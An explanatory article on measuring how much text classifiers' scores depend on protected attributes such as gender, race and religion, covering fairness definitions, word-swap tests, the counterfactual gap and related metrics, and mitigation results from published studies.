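# Measuring how much a text classifier's outputs depend on protected attributes

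## What it means for a prediction to depend on a protected attribute

A text classifier is a program that scores a piece of text on each of a fixed set of labels. Websites use text classifiers to find toxic comments, and researchers have trained them to guess a person's occupation from a short biography. A protected attribute is a category covered by anti-discrimination law. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) uses seven that qualify under US federal law: gender, sexual orientation, religion, nationality, race, age and disability. Each protected attribute has several values, called protected groups, and a text can indicate a group through many identity terms. For example, "woman", "girl" and a typically female first name all indicate the group *female*.

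Natural language processing (NLP) researchers have proposed many measures of how much a score depends on a protected attribute, partly because "depend" has three meanings. Statistical dependence means that average scores differ between groups. Functional dependence means that a text's score changes when someone edits its identity terms. Causal dependence means that the score would have been different had the person belonged to another group. A classifier's scores can depend on the attribute in one of these senses but not in another.

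### Scores, thresholds and features

If the only labels are toxic and non-toxic, the classifier's output can be described by a single score between 0 and 1, which is the probability it gives to "toxic". A threshold turns the score into a decision. For example, a site might hide every comment that scores above 0.7.

The same score can affect people differently depending on the decision it is used for. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) imagine a model that gives a high score to any comment containing "gay". If a site deletes high-scoring comments, the model disadvantages people who want to discuss anything gay-related. If moderators instead read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing the word appear sooner than other comments. The paper therefore distinguishes "unintended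 bias", a property of the model, from "fairness", a property of how people use it.

The score is also harder to interpret as a probability than it looks. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the toxicity service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw normalised its scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike real comment sections, so a score of 0.8 does not measure how severe a comment is or how many readers would object to it. A difference of 0.1 between two texts' scores is a difference in the classifier's output, and estimating a difference in harm from it requires further evidence.

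Classifiers compute with numbers, so each text must first be converted into a set of features. The simplest scheme has one feature per word in the vocabulary, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the text and 0 otherwise. Neural networks usually start from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from a large body of text so that words from similar contexts have similar lists. Embeddings make the protected attribute harder to locate because information about gender, for example, is spread over the embeddings of many words that are not themselves gendered. This information is also hard to remove. According to *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019), a standard procedure for removing gender from embeddings made an occupation classifier more biased, because it gave the classifier a less noisy channel for the same demographic information.

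### Harmless comments with high scores

Much of this work began with a problem that came up in toxicity models around 2017. Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw trained neural networks on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not. Early versions of the model gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man".

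This happens because the word "gay" occurred in 3% of toxic comments in the training data but in only 0.5% of all comments. If the training data had the same share of toxic comments as the test set, about 9.6%, then roughly 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic. A model that treats the word as a sign of toxicity is therefore right more often than not on the training data, but it misclassifies the harmless sentences that people complain about.

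To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues inserted identity terms into template sentences such as "I am a …" and "I hate all …", producing 77,000 short texts, half of them toxic. For each term, they computed the false positive rate (the share of harmless texts that the model flags), took its absolute difference from the overall rate, and summed these differences over all terms. Next, they retrained the model with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that the worst-affected terms would also occur in harmless text. The sum fell by 29%, which left most of the disparity in place, and the model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones about as well as before (0.959 against 0.960, where 1 is perfect). When they instead added the same number of random passages, the sum of differences rose slightly.

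Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) reported in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that a baseline toxicity model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance.

These models are now outdated, but newer systems show the same pattern. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services during 2024 and found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. In the most extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although 200 of the 400 were harmless.

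A classifier small enough to work through by hand is useful for comparing measures. Take one that looks for four words. Let $h$, $g$, $m$ and $q$ equal 1 if "hate", "gay", "Muslim" and "mosque" respectively occur in the text, and 0 otherwise. The log-odds of "toxic" are

$$z = -2 + 3h + 3g + 2m + q$$

and the score is $f = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Every other word adds 0. "Some people are gay" has $z = -2 + 3 = 1$ and scores 0.731. "Some people are straight" has $z = -2$ and scores 0.119. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would hide the first comment and publish the second. This toy classifier gives "gay" exactly as much weight as "hate", which is a caricature of the 2017 models, though perhaps not a very unkind one. It also gives some weight to "mosque", which is not an identity term but a proxy, a feature that correlates with the protected attribute.

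### Whose attribute

A text can involve several people, and the protected attribute may belong to any of them. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) separates the gender of the person a text is about, the person it is addressed to, and the person speaking. In "I am a gay man", the author is also the person mentioned, but "Some people are gay" may refer only to other people and gives no information about who wrote it.

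In biographies, the protected attribute belongs to the person the text is about. One widely used dataset contains 397,340 biographies, collected from web crawls between 2014 and 2018. Deleting every "she" and "he" from such texts does not hide the person's gender, because ordinary words also indicate it. In Wikipedia biographies, Dinan and colleagues found "presiding" and "oversee" among the verbs most over-represented for men, and "modelling" and "cooking" among those most over-represented for women.

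Most measurements concern the people a text mentions rather than its author, mainly because datasets seldom record who wrote a comment, and guessing an author's race or religion from their writing raises privacy problems. These measurements can therefore miss differences in how a classifier scores text by authors from different groups. For example, a toxicity classifier might score comments *about* every group alike but still give higher scores to comments *by* members of one group because of how they write.

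### Statistical dependence

Write $A$ for the protected group, $Y$ for the correct label (1 for toxic), and $\hat{Y}$ for the classifier's decision. A classifier satisfies demographic parity if it flags texts from both groups at the same rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

The corresponding condition for scores is that $f(X)$ has the same distribution in both groups. Any difference between the two distributions, such as in the average score, is a group disparity.

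Demographic parity ignores the correct labels, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that it can rule out even a perfect classifier. Suppose comments that mention Muslims really are abusive more often than comments that mention Methodists. A classifier that made no mistakes at all would then flag the two kinds at different rates. Their alternative, equalized odds, compares only texts with the same correct label:

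$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Equalized odds requires the false positive rate ($y=0$) and the true positive rate ($y=1$) to be equal across groups. A perfect classifier always satisfies this criterion. If a classifier's score is independent of $A$ given $Y$, then decisions made by thresholding the score satisfy equalized odds at every threshold.

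The moderation audit by Hartmann and colleagues states two assumptions behind comparing error rates between groups. First, the labels must be correct. If the raters over-flagged texts about one group, a classifier that also over-flags them will look accurate. Second, the texts about each group must be about equally difficult. If one group's texts include more borderline cases, its error rates will be higher even if the classifier takes no account of the group.

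### Functional dependence

Here the comparison is between two versions of a single text. Let $x$ be the original and $\Phi(x)$ the set of its counterfactual texts, meaning edited versions in which the protected group has changed. Garg and colleagues require that

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and all } x' \in \Phi(x)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Nothing in the condition refers to correct labels or to how common each text is. The counterfactual gap (an average of such score differences), prediction sensitivity (a derivative) and the reliance score (a share of one prediction that falls on identity terms) are all ways to put a size on functional dependence.

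Predictions can depend statistically on a protected attribute without depending on it causally. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, describe loan software that considers only an applicant's income and savings. Older applicants have more of both on average, so the software approves more of them, but changing the age on an application doesn't change the decision. Similarly, suppose a text classifier scores comments only on whether they contain the word "hate". If comments that mention Muslims contain "hate" more often than other comments do, their average score is higher, even though swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" doesn't change any comment's score.

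Functional dependence without statistical dependence is slightly harder to construct. In another version of the loan example, Galhotra and colleagues divide applicants into two invented races, green and purple. The software approves the 30% of green applicants with the largest savings and a random 30% of purple applicants. The approval rates are equal, even though race determines which rule applies to an applicant. A simpler case is cancellation, where changing race turns one applicant's yes into a no and another's no into a yes, so the average stays the same.

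Garg and colleagues give an example of how a classifier can satisfy equalized odds even though its predictions change when identity terms are swapped. Suppose two identity terms never occur in the same contexts. A classifier can be right about every text in the dataset, which satisfies equalized odds, but wrong about every text once the terms are swapped, because the dataset contains no swapped texts. Conversely, a classifier can give identical scores to both versions of every text but violate equalized odds because it is accurate only in the contexts where one of the terms usually appears.

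One might hope that some cleverer statistic would reveal functional dependence from the scores alone. Hardt and colleagues proved that none can, if it uses only the correct labels, the groups and the scores. They construct two worlds. In one of them, the best available score for predicting whether someone repays a loan is

$$R = X_1 + X_2$$

where $X_2$ could be financial activity and $X_1$ is a stand-in for the protected group, such as the language spoken at home. In the other world the best score is $R = X_3$, where $X_3$ is income, and income alone determines the chance of repayment. With suitable probabilities, the joint distribution of label, group and score comes out exactly the same in both worlds. The score in one world profiles people by group and the score in the other does not, so any test of this kind has to return the same verdict on both. Even having the features does not settle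 it, because $X_3$ could simply equal $X_1 + X_2$. One has to know what the features mean.

### Causal dependence

Editing a field on a form is not the same as asking how things would have gone for a person of another race. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, formalise the latter question. They start from a causal model: a set of equations that state how each observed variable arises from others and from background factors $U$, which nothing else in the model causes. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for a person with features $x$ in group $a$,

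$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every other group $a'$. Here $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction that results from setting the group to $a'$ and letting everything downstream of it change accordingly, while $\hat{Y}_{a}$ keeps the person's actual group. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) has a plainer reading: given what we know about this person, we would have made the same prediction had their protected attribute been different.

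Computing the right-hand side takes three steps: inferring background factors from what is known about the person, replacing the equation for $A$ with the new value, and running the remaining equations with the same background factors to get new features and, from them, a new prediction.

Their red car example shows how much this differs from functional dependence. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive driving causes accidents and also makes people prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. In the simplest version, let race be $A$, aggression $U$, accidents $Y = U$, and the taste for red cars $X = A + U$.

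An insurer that leaves out race and predicts from car colour alone charges one race more for no reason. Editing the race field has no effect on the premium, but if the customer had been of another race, their car colour and premium would have been different. If the insurer uses both race ($A$) and car colour ($X$), the best prediction is $X - A$, which equals $U$. Editing only the race field shifts this prediction by the full change in $A$, so the prediction functionally depends on race. In the causal counterfactual, however, $X$ changes along with $A$, and the two changes cancel, leaving the prediction at $U$. Kusner and colleagues show that this holds for linear models in general, so a regression on both race and car colour is counterfactually fair here, while one that omits race is not.

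The causal version is very hard to apply to text. If the subject of a biography had been a man instead of a woman, the pronouns would have changed, but the schools, the jobs and the biographer's adjectives might have changed too. Working out the alternative text would require a causal model of how a person's life becomes a biography, and nobody has a convincing one. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the definition can't be applied until someone decides which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. Garg and colleagues acknowledge a more basic objection, that if race is a social construction, it may make little sense to imagine changing a person's race along with everything that goes with it.

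They get around this by intervening on words instead of people. That is reasonable, but it has made the field's vocabulary confusing. In NLP papers, "counterfactual fairness" usually refers to a test that swaps identity terms and compares the scores. In the terms used here, that is a test for functional dependence. As the red car example shows, passing it neither implies nor follows from counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it.

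### Similar people, similar outcomes

An older idea sits behind the functional test. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose that a fair classifier treats similar individuals similarly, a principle now known as individual fairness. They assume a metric $d(x,y)$ for how different two individuals are *with respect to the task at hand*, and a classifier $M$ that gives each individual a probability distribution over outcomes. The classifier is fair if, for every pair,

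$$D(Mx, My) \le d(x, y)$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two distributions. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: outputs may not lie further apart than inputs do. One choice for $D$ is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. With only two outcomes this reduces to the difference between two scores, and the condition becomes $|f(x) - f(y)| \le d(x,y)$.

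"Fairness Through Awareness" proposes individual fairness partly because demographic parity permits some blatant unfairness. Suppose the most talented students in one group go into engineering, while the most talented in the other go into finance. An employer who recruits from finance in both groups can hire at equal rates and still miss the most talented people in the first group. A cynical employer could also hire unqualified members of a group on purpose, to justify not hiring from it later.

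Individual fairness does not guarantee parity between groups. If the metric lies between 0 and 1, the largest difference in outcome rates that an individually fair classifier can produce between two groups equals the earthmover distance between them, which is the smallest average distance that one group's members must be moved to make their distribution match the other's. Outcome rates are therefore nearly equal when the groups are close under the metric, but may differ more when they are far apart.

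Whether a classifier passes then depends on the metric. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They want it to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. No regulator has issued a metric for sentences. The word-swap condition of Garg and colleagues amounts to a very partial metric, which sets the distance between a text and its counterfactual texts to $\epsilon$ and leaves all other pairs unconstrained. Under any such metric with a small $\epsilon$, the toy classifier fails on the pair "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight".

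## Swapping identity words and comparing the scores

A researcher can test a classifier for functional dependence by editing the identity terms in a text, running the classifier again and measuring how much the score changes. This works on any classifier that accepts text, including commercial services whose weights and training data are secret. Reducing thousands of score differences to one number is harder. Researchers use several formulas for this, and a classifier that does badly on one can get a perfect result on another.

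### The counterfactual gap

Garg and colleagues start from a list $\mathcal{A}$ of identity terms. For any two terms $a$ and $a'$ on the list, a substitution function $\Phi_{a,a'}$ replaces every $a$ in a text with $a'$ and every $a'$ with $a$. A text that contains neither term has no counterfactual text for that pair. Running through all the pairs gives the full set of counterfactual texts:

$$\Phi(x) = \bigcup_{a \neq a' \in \mathcal{A}} \Phi_{a,a'}(x)$$

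With fifty terms on the list, a comment that contains one of them has 49 counterfactual texts. The classifier scores them all, and the counterfactual gap is the average absolute difference from the original score:

$$\mathrm{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

The gap for a dataset is the mean of $\mathrm{gap}(x)$ over all texts that have at least one counterfactual text. Because it is a mean, a small gap does not guarantee that a classifier meets the fairness condition with tolerance $\epsilon$, which must hold for every pair.

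With the toy classifier and a list containing only "gay" and "straight", "Some people are gay" has one counterfactual text, and its gap is $|0.731 - 0.119| = 0.612$. "Some people are straight" has the same gap.

A longer list breaks this symmetry. Suppose the list has fifty terms, including "gay" and "Muslim", and the toy classifier ignores the other 48. The gap for "Some people are gay" is then 0.604, since nearly every substitution replaces "gay" with a term that doesn't raise the score. The gap for "Some people are straight" drops to 0.020, since only two of its 49 substitutions change the score. A dataset's gap therefore depends on which identity terms its writers happened to use, as well as on the classifier. Gaps from two studies are hard to compare unless the word lists and the texts match.

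### Fifty terms in a toxicity model

Garg and colleagues trained convolutional neural networks, which pick out short patterns of neighbouring words, on 160,000 Wikipedia comments labelled by human raters. They took the 50 identity terms from the earlier Jigsaw study by Dixon and colleagues, used 35 in training, and held out 12 to test whether any improvement carried over to new words. They used the remaining three, which were two-word terms, only in the evaluation.

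They measured the gap on comments from a different internet forum, where identity terms were more common. They used only comments of at most ten tokens (roughly, words), because substitutions are more likely to make sense in short comments. They also focused on non-toxic comments, because toxic ones more often have asymmetric counterfactuals, meaning edited texts whose correct label differs from the original's.

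On these non-toxic comments, an ordinary network had a gap of 0.140, meaning that replacing one identity term with another changed the score by 0.14 on average. That average includes many pairs of terms that the network scored similarly, so individual shifts could be much larger, such as the 0.96 difference between "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight".

### Three remedies

Garg and colleagues then tried to shrink the gap in three ways. *Blindness* replaces every listed term with the same placeholder, so that the network can tell that a text mentions some identity but not which one. *Augmentation* adds counterfactual texts to the training data, with the same labels as the originals. *Logit pairing* adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

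$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \Phi(x)}\, |g(x) - g(x')|$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary training loss, $g$ is the log-odds (the $z$ of the toy classifier), and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. To save computation, training used one random counterfactual text per comment instead of averaging over all of them.

The table gives Garg and colleagues' results on non-toxic comments, followed by two group disparities. The true negative rate is the share of non-toxic comments that the classifier doesn't flag, and the true positive rate is the share of toxic comments that it does. Each disparity is the average absolute difference in one of these rates across all pairs of identity terms.

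| Model | Gap, 35 trained terms | Gap, 12 held-out terms | True negative rate disparity | True positive rate disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
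| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Blindness guarantees a gap of zero, but the scores can still be wrong. The blinded network gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.61, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would hide both. The placeholder scored 0.54 on its own, apparently because it had picked up the toxic associations of the words it replaced. With logit pairing at λ = 5, both sentences scored 0.14, so the site would leave these harmless comments up. The gap is near zero for both networks and doesn't show this difference, because it compares the scores with each other rather than with the correct label.

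Surprisingly, augmentation lowered the gap only to 0.127, and on a separate set of non-toxic template sentences the gap rose from 0.180 to 0.226.

All the networks ranked toxic above harmless comments about equally well overall (0.962 to 0.964, where 1 is perfect), but their errors were distributed differently across groups. Blindness and strong logit pairing roughly halved the disparity in true negative rates but widened the disparity in true positive rates. They also missed more abuse. Among comments with identity terms, the λ = 5 network missed 83 toxic ones that the baseline caught, and caught 20 that the baseline missed. One of the researchers judged the counterfactual asymmetric in 27 of the 83. Only the mildest penalty, λ = 0.05, improved all four columns of the table, and it left half of the gap.

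The same trade-off appears in a newer architecture. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues applied augmentation to BERT, a pretrained language model that developers often adapt into classifiers. Exchanging terms for Black and white people changed the score by an average of 3.17 percentage points before augmentation and 0.50 afterwards. But the difference between the two groups' false negative rates (the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses) grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points, which someone who tracked only the score differences would have missed.

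### Words that are not on the list

In Garg and colleagues' results, nearly all of the improvement was confined to the words used in training. On the 12 held-out words, the baseline gap was 0.091, and the best remedy reduced it only to 0.076. Blindness left it at 0.090, and a variant of logit pairing that used only non-toxic comments raised it slightly, to 0.095.

In one pair of the paper's example sentences, "Muslim" was a training term and "Christian" was held out. The baseline, which had no remedy applied, scored "Some people are Muslim" 0.46 and "Some people are Christian" 0.04, a difference of 0.42. The blinded network scored them 0.61 and 0.16, a difference of 0.45. It therefore scored this pair less equally than the baseline did, even though it had a perfect gap on its own list of terms.

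A near-zero gap is evidence only about the listed words, not about their proxies. Suppose a developer removes the toy classifier's weight on "Muslim" but not its weight on "mosque". Every substitution of "Muslim" now leaves the score unchanged, but "They met at the mosque" still scores 0.269, against 0.119 for "They met at the church". Garg and colleagues illustrate a related limit of blindness with "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where changing the group properly requires changing two words.

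Something like this may have happened in Hartmann and colleagues' audit of commercial moderation services. Google's service wrongly flagged so many harmless texts about certain groups that the researchers expected swapping terms for Muslims to change its scores a lot, but it didn't. One explanation they offer is that other words, such as "Islam", had caused the false positives. They could not confirm this, and Google's scores also varied a lot, but the case shows that a classifier can make many errors on texts about a group even when a swap test finds no large score difference for that group.

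One response is to lengthen the list, as *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (2022) does. It also combines substitution with blindness in the logit pairing penalty. Substitution is meant to suit attributes such as race, which have a limited number of sensible pairs, while blindness is meant for long inventories such as the names of public figures. This covers more words, but the result still needs testing on words that the longer list leaves out.

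A list of identity terms made for one language and country also doesn't work well in another. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) had to adapt an English list as well as translate it. They added "Moroccan", because Moroccans are a prominent minority in the Netherlands, and left out "Sikh", which they judged irrelevant to Dutch hate speech. Dutch also often has separate words for the noun and the adjective, such as "Nederlander" and "Nederlands". Their final list had 85 terms, which they inserted into 17 toxic and 17 non-toxic short phrases such as "hug [identity term]".

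Bauer and colleagues' baseline model had a gap of 0.36 on the non-toxic phrases, and four kinds of augmentation all reduced it to 0.011 or less. On the toxic phrases, augmentation raised the gap from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32. They call this increase counterintuitive and suspect that unrealistic counterfactual texts added noise to the training data. The average gap over both kinds of phrase still fell, from 0.24 to between 0.10 and 0.16, even though the models had become less consistent on the toxic phrases. They also took the terms for the training data and the test phrases from the same list, with none held out, so we can't tell from the near-zero gaps how the models treat other words.

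### Replacing pronouns with names

A classifier can react to the names of particular people too. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, report that a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. They take ordinary comments that contain a pronoun such as "she" or "him", replace the pronoun with each name $n$ from a list $N$, and compute four quantities from the scores.

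Write $x_n$ for the comment with the name inserted, $T$ for the set of comments that the classifier labels toxic in their original form, and $T_n$ for the set it labels toxic once they contain the name $n$. Then:

$$\mathrm{ScoreSens}(n) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[f(x_n) - f(x)]$$

$$\mathrm{ScoreDev} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\mathrm{sd}_{n}\, f(x_n)]$$

$$\mathrm{ScoreRange} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\max_{n} f(x_n) - \min_{n} f(x_n)]$$

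$$\mathrm{LabelDist} = \mathbb{E}_{n}\left[1 - \frac{|T \cap T_n|}{|T \cup T_n|}\right]$$

ScoreSens is the average signed change in score that one name causes. ScoreDev and ScoreRange measure how widely one comment's scores spread as the name varies. LabelDist applies the classification threshold first. For each name, it is the share of comments flagged as toxic in only one version, out of those flagged in at least one. Suppose a classifier flags 100 comments in their original form, and swapping in a name unflags ten of them and flags ten others. Then 90 comments are flagged in both versions and 110 in at least one, so the distance is $1 - 90/110 = 0.18$.

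Prabhakaran and colleagues drew 1,000 comments of at most 50 words from each of four sources: Facebook replies to politicians, Facebook replies to other public figures, Reddit, and the fitness forum Fitocracy. The names they swapped in belonged to controversial celebrities, chosen by how often people edited their Wikipedia pages.

For the toxicity model, ScoreRange was 0.103 to 0.118 across the four sources, and ScoreDev was 0.022 to 0.025. A sentiment model, which rates how positive or negative a text is, had a ScoreRange of 0.360 to 0.420. Its scale runs from −1 to +1, twice the width of the toxicity scale, but even after halving its figures, it was about 1.7 times as sensitive as the toxicity model. Adding names to the list can increase ScoreRange, the distance between the highest and lowest score, but never reduce it, so ranges from lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

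A score range of about 0.1 can change the labels of comments near the threshold. LabelDist for the same toxicity model was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. This means that, of the comments the model labelled toxic with either the pronoun or the name, roughly 10–40% changed label when one replaced the other.

The size of the shift also depended on the comment. Its correlation with the original score was −0.48, so names moved low-scoring comments more. The toy classifier shows the same pattern with identity terms. Replacing "gay" with "straight" lowers the log-odds by 3 in both "They hate gay people" and "Some people are gay", but the score falls by only 0.251 in the first (from 0.982 to 0.731), compared with 0.612 in the second, because scores flatten out as they approach 1. Log-odds don't flatten out, which is an argument for penalising differences in log-odds, as logit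 pairing does. Real toxic comments need not follow this pattern, though. In Garg and colleagues' data, the baseline gap was larger on toxic comments (0.241) than on non-toxic ones, perhaps because some of the toxic comments were toxic only because of the group they named.

Celebrity names are weak evidence about protected groups. The clearest pattern in the ScoreSens figures was by career, with politicians and actors receiving higher toxicity scores than musicians and athletes. Measuring differences between groups requires putting group terms into the same formulas, as Hartmann and colleagues did in their moderation audit. They paired 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding dominant group, and compared scores on 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs made from real posts.

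They subtracted the marginalised group's score from the dominant group's, so a negative number means the service scored the marginalised group's texts as more hateful. LGBTQIA+ terms had the strongest negative results on every service. Terms for Latinx people mostly scored as *less* hateful than "white". As with the celebrity names, the differences were mostly larger in harmless texts than in hateful ones. The choice of word also mattered within a group. The average was −0.24 for "gay" but only −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+", so testing only the broader label would have made the difference look small.

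### Sentences built from templates

Real comments are messy, and swapping identity terms in them often produces nonsense. Many researchers therefore write short sentence templates with a slot for the identity term. The resulting sentences are grammatical and differ only in that term. Researchers can also test every group in every context, including combinations that seldom occur in real data. But the sentences are simple and artificial, and results can depend on their wording.

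Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, used this method on a large scale. Their Equity Evaluation Corpus has 8,640 sentences built from eleven templates, such as "The conversation with ⟨person⟩ was ⟨emotional situation word⟩". The ⟨person⟩ slot is filled with a noun phrase, such as "my mom" or "my dad", or with one of forty first names common among African American or European American women or men. They added the corpus to a public competition as an extra test set "of unknown origin". Fifty teams ran their systems on it without knowing its purpose, which produced 219 sets of scores for the intensity of anger, fear, joy and sadness and for overall sentiment.

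For each system, Kiritchenko and Mohammad paired sentences that differed only in gender or race and tested whether the average signed difference in scores was zero. Depending on the task, 75% to 86% of systems gave consistently higher scores to one gender, and 76% to 92% did so for one race. Most systems rated sentences with African American names as angrier, more fearful and sadder, and sentences with European American names as more joyful. The average differences were small. Among systems with a significant gender difference, the average was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the largest difference for a single pair was 0.34. Whether a consistent difference of 0.03 matters depends on the application, as they note.

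Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, applied Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to disability terms. They used ten templates, such as "I have a ⟨group⟩ friend", to produce 1,920 sentences, including a control set with no group term, and ran four sentiment tools and two toxicity models on them. ScoreSens here measures the effect of adding a term rather than swapping one for another. Clinical terms such as "hearing loss" lowered the average sentiment score by 0.25 on VADER, which looks words up in a dictionary of ratings. On TextBlob, another sentiment tool, clinical terms had no average effect, but everyday terms such as "deaf" and "blind" lowered the score by 0.21.

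Venkit and colleagues conclude that all six tools are biased against people with disabilities, but their comparison group makes this less clear for Google's sentiment tool. Inserting common adjectives such as "new" and "big" lowered its score by 0.05, slightly more than the clinical terms (0.04) or the everyday ones (0.02). Any added word can move a score a little, so a measured sensitivity is easier to interpret alongside a figure for irrelevant words, which few studies of identity terms report.

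In the disability results, clinical terms had a ScoreSens of 0.01 for one toxicity model, which is almost no effect, but a LabelDist of 0.93, which is almost the largest possible effect. This is probably because sentences about friends and neighbours are almost never toxic. If only a handful cross the threshold in either version, a few changes are enough to make the two sets of flagged sentences almost completely different.

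### Where averages cancel

An invented corpus of two comments shows how much the formulas' results can differ. Each comment scores 0.5. Inserting term A raises the first comment's score to 0.7 and lowers the second's to 0.3. Inserting term B does the reverse.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| ScoreSens, for A and for B | 0 |
| Individual unfairness score (defined below) | 0 |
| Counterfactual gap | 0.2 |
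| ScoreDev | 0.2 |
| ScoreRange | 0.4 |
| LabelDist at a threshold of 0.6 | 1 |

ScoreSens is zero because it keeps the sign of each difference, so A's effects on the two comments cancel. This can happen with a neural network, where a word's effect depends on its context, but not with the toy classifier, where each word pushes the score in the same direction in every text.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad's results contain evidence of such cancellation. On the anger task, 12 of 46 submissions showed no significant gender difference and so passed the test. But when these systems scored the female version of a sentence higher, the difference averaged 0.042, and when they scored it lower, it averaged 0.043. For the 21 submissions that gave consistently higher anger scores to sentences about women, the corresponding averages were 0.019 and 0.014. Changing the gender of one word therefore moved the scores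 of the systems that passed two or three times as far as it moved the scores of those 21. Most of the systems that passed also did poorly on the competition's main task, so their scores were probably just erratic.

Signed averages and absolute differences are both useful. A signed average shows which group gets higher scores, and random jitter that harms no group in particular rightly cancels out. The counterfactual gap, which uses absolute differences, has no direction, and jitter inflates it. For a moderation service, the signed average helps show whether one group's comments are removed more often, while the absolute difference helps show whether a given comment's removal depends on the group it mentions.

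A less obvious kind of cancellation occurs *within* a single text. Wang and colleagues measure what they call individual unfairness. Let $G$ be the set of groups, $g$ the group that the text mentions, and $x^{(g')}$ the version that mentions group $g'$ instead. The individual unfairness score is

$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \left| f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f(x^{(g')}) \right|$$

where $f$ is the score of whichever label the classifier predicted for the original text. They average it over a dataset in the same way as the counterfactual gap. The only difference is that the absolute value sits outside the mean instead of inside it. By the triangle inequality, $\mathrm{IU}(x)$ can never exceed $\mathrm{gap}(x)$ for the same counterfactual texts, and it is smaller whenever some substitutions raise the score and others lower it.

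Suppose a comment about Jews scores 0.5, and the same comment scores 0.3 when rewritten to be about Christians and 0.7 when rewritten to be about Muslims. The mean of the two counterfactual scores is 0.5, so the individual unfairness score is 0, while the counterfactual gap is 0.2. If the original comment had been about Christians or Muslims, both measures would be 0.3. With equal numbers of comments about each religion, the dataset average is 0.20 for individual unfairness and 0.27 for the counterfactual gap. In the individual unfairness score, the differences cancel for whichever group the classifier ranks in the middle, so comments about that group look as if their scores did not depend on religion.

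With only two groups, each text has a single counterfactual, so the two measures give the same result. Wang and colleagues compare two groups for race and two for gender, so this problem does not affect those figures, including the fall from 3.17 to 0.50 after augmentation. Their figures for religion, which compare three groups, may understate the dependence.

*Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) criticises Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis for averaging over all sentences, and instead examines how a term's effect varies between mild and hostile contexts. Its 33 templates range from "You are a person" to "I really hate it when person is there". Replacing "person" with a given term shifts the score of each template, and the study keeps all 33 shifts as a profile of that term. It then groups terms with similar profiles. Two terms with the same average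 shift can end up in different groups if, for example, one raises the scores of friendly sentences and the other raises only the scores of hostile sentences.

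## Which edited texts make a valid comparison

A score difference measures dependence on the protected attribute only if the edited text is a fair comparison. If an edit leaves a sentence ungrammatical, for example, the classifier may be reacting to the grammar. A counterfactual text should therefore meet four conditions:

1. It reads naturally.
2. It changes every cue to the protected group.
3. It changes nothing else.
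4. Its correct label is the same as the original's.

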